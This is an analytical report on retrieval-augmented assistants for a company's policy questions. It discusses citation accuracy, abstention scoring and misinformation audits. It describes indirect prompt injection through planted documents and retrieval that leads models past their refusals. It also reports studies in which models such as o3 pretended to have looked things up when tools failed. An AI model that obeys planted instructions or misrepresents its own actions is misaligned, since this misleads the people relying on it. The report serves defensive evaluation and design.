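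In a comparison of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three question sets, the graphs of the correct answers had longer chains of influence and more links, and depended less on any single point. They also had more activity in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18. Qwen-3 8B showed similar structural differences.

Guo and colleagues then studied 667 questions whose passages mixed helpful and unhelpful text. When the model answered wrongly, the words of the question influenced each other less, and the question had more direct influence on answer words that matched the passages. They think the model selects text that resembles the question before it has properly represented what the question means.

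To test this explanation, they changed the attention weights while the model was running. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages. In the later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer being written. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers.

This is better evidence than the graphs alone, because the researchers changed something and accuracy rose. But the gain seems to have been measured on the same 667 questions that suggested the change, and on only one small model. The method also holds attention fixed, so the graphs can't explain why the model attended to one passage rather than another. Finally, hard questions may produce both shorter chains and wrong answers, without one causing the other.

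The graphs may have a practical use before they provide an explanation. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on them to predict which answers were wrong, and it was about 11.5% more accurate on average than asking the model to judge its own answer. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet couldn't use it.

Guo and colleagues argue that models rely too heavily on the passages they are given, while Elchafei and colleagues argue that models ignore them. Both could be true of different questions. The first result comes from passages chosen to include unhelpful text, and the second comes partly from passages that contained too little information. Neither team tested a current large model, so neither paper is a good enough reason to tune the company's assistant to rely on passages more or less.

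### Planted passages and hidden instructions

Someone can also deliberately write a passage to mislead the model. A planted passage works only if the search ranks it highly and the model relies on it. The first condition is often easier to meet, because keyword and embedding search don't check who wrote a text or whether it is true.

One document can be enough to change what a model will say. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked their five models 346 questions that sought dangerous information. The models gave the accurate answer 6–26% of the time without documents, and 41–91% of the time when one of the supplied documents contained that answer. The documents were ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the researchers note that the set-up could also represent a planted document.

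An attacker may also put instructions for the model in a document, which is called indirect prompt injection. The answering model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the passages as a single stream of text, and nothing in that format guarantees that it will treat the passages only as information. The attacker's instructions may be invisible to a human reader. If the assistant only answers questions, the harm is limited to bad answers and any information they reveal. An assistant that can also send email or change files could do much more damage.

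The company's best protection is to control who can add or edit documents and to keep a record of every change. Developers can also remove invisible text and label the passages as reference material, not instructions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest filters at several points, including the question, the retrieved passages and the finished answer. Any filter will miss some attacks, so the assistant shouldn't be able to take consequential actions without a person's approval.

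A system that searches the open web can't control who writes the pages it retrieves. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and tracks false claims, argues that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Blocking the network's websites isn't enough, because it also posts on social media. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the sites directly in March 2025, then started citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

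### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

NewsGuard regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims in the news. Its August 2025 audit tested ten chatbots on ten claims. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the testers put each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a leading way that assumed it was true, and in a malicious way designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The first two rows below come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the third is calculated by subtraction.

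| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rebutted the claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers to web search. Chatbots began to search for answers to news questions they used to decline, and some of what they found was false. Searching also led them to give more correct answers. NewsGuard has elsewhere used a "failure rate" that counts both non-responses and false claims, including for seven languages in *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025). On that measure, the chatbots improved from 49% to 35%.

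Whether the chatbots got better overall between 2024 and 2025 depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose a rebuttal earns one point, a non-response earns nothing and a false answer loses *c* points. Per hundred questions, the 2024 chatbots score 51 − 18*c* and the 2025 chatbots score 65 − 35*c*. The scores are equal when *c* is 14/17, or about 0.82. If a false answer does as much harm as a rebuttal does good (*c* = 1), the more cautious 2024 chatbots score slightly higher, 33 to 30.

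Web search can't be the whole explanation either, because Perplexity was already a search product in 2024, when it rebutted every claim. In August 2025, it repeated 46.67% of them, according to The Decoder.

Each chatbot's figure comes from only 30 prompts, so one answer changes it by 3.3 percentage points. Claude's 10% is three false answers, and Gemini's rise from 7% to 17% is a change from two to five. The 35% is also a poor estimate of what ordinary users see, because two-thirds of the prompts were leading or malicious.

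Six of the ten chatbots, including Claude, repeated an invented story that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Mediafax's *Cele mai populare 10 chatbot-uri cu inteligență artificială furnizează utilizatorilor informații false* reports that the story came from an imitation of a Romanian news channel and used AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice.

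Researchers dispute how much of this is due to deliberate manipulation. A small study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence that flooding the web had corrupted chatbots. They argue that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites when credible sources have published little on the subject, a gap known as a data void. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, an opinion piece that makes the same case, reports false claims in only 5% of answers, against 33% in an earlier NewsGuard test. About 8% of answers referred to Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them.

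The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 33%. The two explanations also overlap, since a propagandist can gain more from a data void than from a well-covered subject. Under either explanation, better ranking won't help retrieval if the only matching pages are false. The company has its own data voids, such as a benefit that only one outdated memo describes.

More recent tests had mixed results. In August 2026, NewsGuard reported on how seven Chinese chatbots handled ten pro-China falsehoods. They failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026). The same month, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a joint experiment with NewsGuard, which used 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The experiment covered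 six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026). The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results offered only false information on the subject.

AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than those ordinary results. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses included useful context and links, and that such queries are rare. Microsoft, whose Bing summaries failed to debunk most of the claims, replied that its AI responses were grounded in search results. That may well be true, but a summary grounded in search results can still repeat false claims from the pages it draws on.

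These results show that systems can treat the same kind of source very differently. Both 2026 tests asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. NewsGuard found that DeepSeek cited Russian state media for the claim that more than a third of the population had signed, while Copilot relied on a fake news site. In NPR's experiment, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. The results don't show whether chatbots have improved since 2025, because the questions and the selection of products have changed. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually gets a better answer. This is his experience rather than a measured effect, but it is easy to try.

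### Unsafe answers from harmless documents

Retrieved passages can also lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. An and colleagues asked their eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. An automatic judge, Llama Guard 2, rated the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

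Removing every harmful set of retrieved paragraphs would have made little difference to the overall rate of unsafe answers. An and colleagues had two models check the sets, and only 5.3% contained a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with the other sets.

The effect varied a lot between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.3% without documents to 0.7% with harmless ones. Gemma-7B's rate fell from 3.4% to 2.2%, but mainly because it was bad at using documents: it also declined 22.2% of the harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given.

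An and colleagues read some of the unsafe answers and found that models had used harmless information for harmful purposes or added material from memory, despite the instruction to use only the documents. For example, a passage about police using GPS trackers became advice on evading pursuit. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. However, their experiment can't show that the documents themselves were the cause, because the instructions changed too.

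Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated some of these factors. They tested their five models with no documents, documents that included the harmful answer, documents on the same subject without it, and unrelated documents. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three automatic judges flagged it. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents included the harmful answer. When the documents were only on the same subject, three models gave unsafe answers roughly as often as with no documents, or less often, and Phi-4 gave them slightly more often. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe. In one case, it refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given related ones, it said they lacked the answer and then supplied one from memory.

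An and colleagues' main finding therefore holds for only some small open models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran each test only once. They left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The judges also disagreed fairly often.

Unrelated documents produced the fewest unsafe answers, which counts against the idea that a longer input alone weakens a model's safeguards. But in many of those cases, the models refused because they lacked information. Phi-4 refused on safety grounds when it was asked about a method for causing fatal car accidents and had no documents. With documents about gardening, it replied only that they didn't mention the subject. A model that declines for that reason may answer once it is given a document that covers the subject.

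## Declining to answer when the documents do not hold the answer

The company's policy documents contain no answer to 100 of the 1,000 questions staff ask. The assistant should decline these, but its retriever returns five passages for every question, however poor the match. If an employee asks about sabbaticals for contractors, which the company has no policy on, the search will find passages about sabbaticals and passages about contractors. The model then has to work out that none of them answers the question.

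Models tend to decline fewer questions once they have passages to read. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that retrieval cut the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's share fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suspect that any text on the subject makes a model more confident. The passages often contain the answer, and declining less is a fault only when they don't, so a fair test has to separate the two cases.

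### Telling whether the passages are enough

Joren and colleagues call the context for a question sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. The test needs only the question and the passages, so a running system can apply it. But the superseded handbook, which gives 22 days of annual leave, also counts as sufficient context.

Under this test, a passage saying "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage would be sufficient if it also said that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Passages that contradict each other are insufficient unless something in them shows which to use, so two undated handbooks giving 22 and 25 days would fail.

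People used this definition to label 115 sets of passages, many of which mentioned names from the question without answering it. Joren and colleagues then tested whether software could reproduce the labels. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one worked example and had it list the smaller questions it needed to settle, answer them from the passages, and give a verdict. Its verdict matched the human label on 107 of the 115 sets, or 93%. A simpler check, whether the passages contained the known correct answer, matched the human label on 81%.

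The table gives the models' results on the 115 questions, using the human labels.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Wrong | Declined | Insufficient: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
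| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude gave the fewest wrong answers of the models tested when the passages were sufficient, and the second most when they weren't. A vendor who tests only answerable questions would miss this difference. Only 63 questions had sufficient context and 52 did not, so one answer moves a figure by nearly two percentage points, but the difference is too large to be noise. All the models date from 2024.

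On three larger question sets, the strongest models were right 35–62% of the time even when the labelling software marked the context insufficient. Some of those questions had yes-or-no answers that a model could guess. In other cases, the model already knew the answer, the passages supplied the one link it was missing, or the label was wrong. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against declining every time the context is insufficient. That makes sense for a general question-answering product, but the company would lose less by always declining in such cases, because a guess at "Can I work from Spain for a month?" is worse than no answer.

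### When the passages hold a false answer

A check for sufficient context can't catch a passage that is complete but false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing evidence with false evidence using the GRAB-RAG benchmark, which repeats the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" condition, all five rank highly in a real search but none contains the answer. In the "misleading" condition, four passages still lack the answer, and the fifth is a genuine passage in which software has replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. For a question about who sang a certain song, the edited passage names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

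Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and told them to abstain if the passages lacked enough information. When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 3% of the questions (no more than 1% in the detailed results). When given a misleading passage, they answered 13.6% to 74.3% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set. About 63% of those answers repeated the name planted in the passage, and 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the average answer rate only slightly, from 41.6% to 37.8%.

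Setiawan counts every answer in the misleading condition as a failure, which is a severe standard. The models were told to answer from the passages, one passage answered the question, and the other four offered no alternative to compare it with. Without any passages, the models got only 12% of these questions right, so they could rarely have identified the planted name as wrong. A model that repeats that name is wrong but grounded in its documents, like the assistant that quotes the superseded handbook. The result is a good reason not to rely on abstention as a defence against bad documents, but it is a poor measure of whether models can detect that an answer is missing.

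The low answer rate when evidence was missing is more surprising, since Joren and colleagues' much larger models often answered wrongly in that situation. The output format may explain part of the difference. Setiawan made the models fill in a form with a field for "answer" or "abstain". Two of the three models answered under 4% of the missing-evidence questions even without an instruction to abstain. The company could easily use a similar form, though nobody has shown that it works as well with longer questions or larger models.

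### A score that charges for wrong answers

Whether to answer a doubtful question depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. The average score per question is

$$Q=P(\text{correct})-k\,P(\text{wrong})$$

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, while declining earns 0. Answering is worthwhile when

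$$p-k(1-p)\ge 0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p\ge\frac{k}{k+1}$$

With *k* = 4, the assistant should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. Ordinary accuracy is the case where *k* = 0, and the threshold is then 0 as well, so no guess is too wild. (The comparison of NewsGuard's 2024 and 2025 chatbots used the same formula, with *c* in place of *k*.)

Suppose the company tries two new versions of its assistant on the 1,000 questions:

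| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | *Q* with *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 873 | 127 | 0 | 87.3% | 0.873 − 0.508 = 0.365 |
| System B | 819 | 31 | 150 | 81.9% | 0.819 − 0.124 = 0.695 |

System A is more accurate, but System B does much better on *Q*. System B gives 54 fewer right answers and 96 fewer wrong ones, so it is better whenever a wrong answer does more than 54/96, or about 0.56, times as much harm as a right one does good. Wrong answers about notice periods or parental leave easily exceed that threshold.

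Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. The argument also applies to models with retrieval, because a guess can still earn credit when a search finds nothing useful. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gives only partial credit. They want to change how these main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence by comparison. Their argument rests on incentives rather than on an experiment that changed the grading and measured the effect on models.

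Models start giving false answers when they first learn to imitate text, and grading can explain why they keep guessing later. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate in producing statements is, roughly, at least twice the error rate in sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only learned to imitate text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

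They propose including a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions, along with the matching penalty, *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the formula above solved for *k*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Their paper mistakenly gives 2 for 75%.) Without a stated penalty, a benchmark favours whichever model happens to be as cautious as the benchmark's designers wanted. Stating it lets an evaluator vary the threshold and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

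Changing *k* can reverse the ranking of real models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. The larger model scores higher when *k* = 1 (0.15 against −0.04) but lower when *k* = 4 (−1.05 against −0.82). A system that declined every question would score 0 and beat both models when *k* = 4, so *Q* is misleading without the share of questions answered.

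### A test of three commercial products

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, used this score to compare three RAG products in August 2026. They took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's test, and collected one web document for each. They loaded the same 1,000 documents into OpenAI's file search (with GPT-5.4), Google's File Search (with Gemini 3 Flash) and CustomGPT.ai (with Claude Sonnet 4.6), and asked every question three times. GPT-5.4 without retrieval served as a baseline. Three models from different companies graded the answers with the systems' names hidden, and all three agreed on 98.9% of them.

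For 18 questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers left those documents in place and used the questions, which they call canaries, to test whether each product would decline to answer. Each question was repeated three times, giving 54 trials per product.

| System | Right | Declined | Accuracy when answering | Absent questions answered | *Q* with *k* = 4 |
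|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4, no retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | not scored | −1.933 |

Retrieval made by far the largest difference. The three products were about equally accurate when they answered, but they differed in how often they did. Google's product answered nearly every question, including almost all of those that the documents didn't cover.

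The scores depend heavily on how Do Rosario and colleagues treat questions whose answers aren't in the documents. They deduct 4 points for any answer to such a question, even a true one, because it can't have come from the documents. Of Google's 53 such answers, 33 were true. Without this rule, the scores would be 0.872 for OpenAI, 0.848 for Google and 0.777 for CustomGPT.ai. The rule affects fewer than 2% of the questions but nearly triples OpenAI's lead over Google. With *k* = 9, it also puts CustomGPT.ai ahead of Google, by 0.645 to 0.588, when Google would otherwise lead by about 0.698 to 0.665. The rule suits a company that wants only documented answers, but someone who just wants the right answer would have good reason to drop it.

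All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products, but they released their logs, and their own product came last of the three on the main score. A bigger problem is the sample of questions whose answers were missing from the documents. There were only 18, they weren't designed for this purpose, and asking each one three times doesn't produce 54 independent questions. The one-question difference between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai, four against three, is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between those two and Google is far too large to dismiss.

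The prompts also differed. The researchers told OpenAI's and Google's products to rely on the documents and gave them wording for declining. They discovered only afterwards that CustomGPT.ai's product had never received the instruction to decline. This makes its tendency to decline more striking, but the abstention rates aren't strictly comparable. The researchers also turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, and they ran Google's product on a Flash model because their account limits ruled out the Pro version. Other settings might well produce different behaviour.

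According to do Rosario and colleagues, a product that never declines to answer can be expected to invent answers about private documents, because its memory contains nothing true about them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The company could test it with little effort by taking 50 questions that its assistant answers well, removing the documents that contain the answers, and asking the questions again.

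### Excessive abstention

An assistant can also decline too often. CustomGPT.ai's product declined in 289 trials where the documents contained the answer, about 10% of such trials. In 258 of these cases, its search had returned no citations, and Do Rosario and colleagues treat declining as the right way to handle a failed search. Declining is honest, but the user still doesn't get an answer that was in the documents. Better retrieval would help in these cases, while a model less willing to decline would only guess.

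*Q* can hide this kind of failure. Suppose that 90 of System B's 150 declined questions are among the 100 with no answer in the documents, and the other 60 are among the 900 answerable ones. System B then declines 6.7% of the questions it should answer and answers 10% of those it should decline. If System A answered 54 of those 60 correctly, its accuracy on them was 90%, which is above the 80% threshold. Giving the same answers would raise System B's score from 0.695 to 0.725. The company should track both rates as well as *Q*.

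Instructing models to abstain can also make them decline questions they would have answered correctly. In Setiawan's tests, adding such an instruction lowered the share of questions that models answered when given good passages from 91.7% to 79.3%. About 54% of the lost answers had been wrong and 46% had been right, so the instruction is worth adding if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good.

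Stricter checks reject far more correct answers. Setiawan also had each model answer again without passages, and made the system decline if this produced a conflicting answer with fairly high confidence. This cut the answer rate with misleading passages to 13.3%, but the system also declined about half of the questions that the model had answered correctly from good passages. A gentler check, which used a separate model to look for contradictions between the passages and the answer given without them, still rejected 31% of those correct answers. For the company, whose policies often differ from what a model has learned about employment law, either check would probably do more harm than good.

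A failed search can support the answer "I didn't find a policy on this", but not "The company has no policy on this". The second answer is a claim about every document, and an employee may act on it.

### Calibrating and training abstention

A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. If the assistant had calibrated confidence estimates, it could apply the threshold from the penalty score directly. A cascade could pass the doubtful questions to the stronger model instead of declining them.

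Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical formula to predict wrong answers from a model's own confidence estimate and a label for whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. The system declines to answer when the score falls below a cutoff that the developer can move. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotpotQA, adding the label improved accuracy on the answered questions by over 5% compared with using confidence alone. The label didn't help Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue, a harder set on which Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time.

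The cheaper labelling model used here read the passages in sections of 1,600 word pieces and accepted them if any one section was enough to answer the question. This check could reject a complete set of evidence when a question has several parts. For example, the question about the employee who dropped from five days a week to three depends on four rules, and these could fall in different sections.

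Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it decline fewer questions and answer more of them wrongly. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 of them. Before this training, the model declined 11.8% of MuSiQue questions and answered 59.4% wrongly. When the replacements were made in examples with insufficient context, the trained model declined 2.2% and answered 74.8% wrongly. One possible reason is that the researchers kept the version of the model that gave the most correct answers, which favours guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe.

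Another approach changes the reward during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give a confidence *q* with each answer. They add a Brier score to the usual right-or-wrong reward, which penalises the squared gap between *q* and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

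The expected penalty is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The penalty is then *p*(1 − *p*), which leaves an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that training this way improved both accuracy and calibration. The system still has to act on the reported chance, for instance by declining to answer when it is below 80%.

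Some evidence suggests that models hold more information about whether a question can be answered than their answers show. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It compared two scores that a model computes just before writing its first word: the highest score for a word that begins an answer and the highest for a word that begins a refusal, such as "I don't know". When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the margin in favour of answering was larger for the answerable question about 81% of the time. However, the margin still favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions.

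Nguyen and colleagues dampened parts of each model and measured the effect on this margin. They found that a small group of components, typically about 5% of the total, strongly influenced the decision. The components that favour declining act in later layers than those that favour answering, and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin, and cut false abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

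Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem as one of control, not knowledge. That seems a little strong, since a signal that ranks one pair in five wrongly leaves plenty of uncertainty. Some of the gain may also come from training the classifier on labelled questions, since the model's own margin had no such training. The classifier did carry over to question sets outside its training data, but like Guo and colleagues' error detector, it needs access to the model's internals.

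### Admitting that a search failed

Sometimes the search itself fails, for example because the index is offline or a website returns an error. The model can then either report the failure or write an answer as though it had looked something up, which is dishonest even if the answer happens to be true.

In August 2025, OpenAI tested how GPT-5 responds when it cannot look up an answer, by disabling the browsing tool or making it return error codes. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or what the model had done. The earlier model o3 gave deceptive responses 61% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking did so 11% of the time. When a question referred to an image that wasn't there, the rates were 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

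OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including ones with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The improvement shows that such training can work, at least on failures like those it covered. The improvement carried over less well to AbstentionBench, an outside test of questions that are vague, rest on false premises or have no answer. There, gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

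For later models, a lower rate of deception in ordinary use wouldn't be comparable with the 11%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test based on ordinary use. OpenAI took anonymised conversations from users of an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last reply, and automatically labelled the results for deceptive behaviour. This gives a better idea of how often users meet the problem, but broken tools are presumably rare in such a sample. OpenAI uses the results mainly to catch large changes for the worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

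The software that runs the search receives any error before the model does, so it can skip the model and show a fixed message. It can also tell the employee whether the search was unavailable or found no matching passages. The model's judgement is needed only when the search returns passages that may not answer the question. To test this, someone can switch off the index on a test copy of the system and ask how many days of leave full-time staff get. An answer of "25 days, according to the leave policy" would be a failure even though the number is right, because the system could not have looked up the policy.

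## Citing sources, and what audits of search assistants found

When the company's assistant answers that full-time staff get 25 days of annual leave, an employee can check the figure by following a link to the leave policy, but only if the linked passage contains it. The way the system attaches citations affects how often linked passages contain the information they are cited for.

### Attaching citations

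The simplest way to get citations is to have the model add them as it writes. The developer numbers the passages and tells the model to put the right number after each statement. The model generates these numbers like any other text, so it can attach a wrong one. Some systems split the job into steps. Command R+, which Cohere trained for RAG, first predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them.

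A system can also add citations after the answer is finished by searching for a passage that supports each statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that such citations can't reflect how the model arrived at its answer. They may still be good enough for checking the answer if the system flags any statement it finds no support for instead of linking it to the nearest match.

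Another method selects and copies exact stretches of text, called spans, from the source document. The system then writes the answer from these spans or displays them directly. Ordinary software can check that each span matches the document, so invented quotations are easy to catch. However, a genuine sentence separated from its heading, like the 20-day rule for fixed-term staff, will still pass this check.

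### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that have a supporting citation. Suppose the assistant gives an answer with four claims and three citations:

| Claim | Citation | Does the passage support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff get 25 days of annual leave. | Leave policy, section 2 | Yes |
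| They can carry over up to five days. | Leave policy, section 5 | Yes |
| They must use those days by 31 March. | None | |
| Managers reply to requests within a week. | Sick-leave policy | No |

Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Two of the four claims have a supporting citation, so recall is 50%. Deleting the sick-leave citation would raise precision to 100% without making the answer easier to check.

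The scores also depend on how the evaluator divides the answer into claims. If the second and third claims count as one, section 5 supports only half of the combined claim. A strict evaluator would then score both precision and recall as 1/3.

Citations on trivial words can distort the scores too. In one of Wallat and colleagues' examples, a model was asked how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. It attached two citations to the word "novel" and three to the title, which was already in the question, but none to the answer, "three months". All five citations could count as supported, for a precision of 100%, even though the reader couldn't use them to check the answer.

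Neither measure covers truth. If the assistant answers "22 days" and cites the superseded handbook, that citation counts as a good one.

### Supporting a claim and producing it

Suppose the staff handbook says the UK's legal minimum is 28 days of leave, and an employee asks what the minimum is. The model might take the number from the handbook, or it might answer from parametric memory and then cite the handbook because the number matches. The two answers look identical, but if the law changes and the company updates the handbook, a model that relies on memory may keep answering 28 and citing the handbook.

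Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped produce it. They use "post-rationalization" for cases where the model already has an answer and then looks for a document that seems to support it.

To look for this, they tested Command R+ on real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. After the model answered, they took a short phrase it had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it onto the end of a different passage. The phrase alone states no fact, so the model shouldn't cite it. They then ran the question again and, when the new answer repeated the phrase (63–70% of the time), checked whether the model now cited the doctored passage for it.

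| Passage that received the phrase | Cited the doctored passage |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Passage judged relevant but not cited before | 57% |
| Passage cited before for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The figure is the failure rate in a test designed to mislead the model, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It's also unclear whether the model was answering from memory. The passage it had originally cited was usually still in the input, so it may have read the answer there and then added an extra citation by matching words, which would be careless but not post-rationalization. The researchers call for tests on more models and data.

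A more direct test is to change the fact in the cited document and ask the question again. The company could do this in a few minutes by changing 25 days to 27 in a test copy of the policy. If the assistant still answers 25 and cites the policy, it isn't relying on the policy. Wallat and colleagues say faithful citations should pass this kind of test, but their experiment tested a different condition.

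### Audits of news answers

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight search assistants could identify the source of a quotation. They chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every assistant an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, and they graded the replies by hand.

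Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* found that the assistants answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, sometimes even when it had identified the article correctly. The paid products, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more right answers than their free equivalents but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined to answer less often.

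Some of the publishers block the assistants' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so an assistant may have had no direct access to the article. The researchers expected it to decline to answer when it had no access. Access didn't guarantee a good answer. Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, has a content deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the ten Chronicle excerpts and gave no link for it.

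OpenAI replied that it had worked with partners to improve the accuracy of citations, and Microsoft said that it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers. Neither company addressed the specific findings. The researchers acknowledge that people may not typically use chatbots to trace excerpts, and that they ran each query only once. Chatbots can answer the same question differently at different times, a problem that Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* also discusses.

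*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger audit that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, came closer to everyday use. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing issues were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy issues at 20%.

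| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
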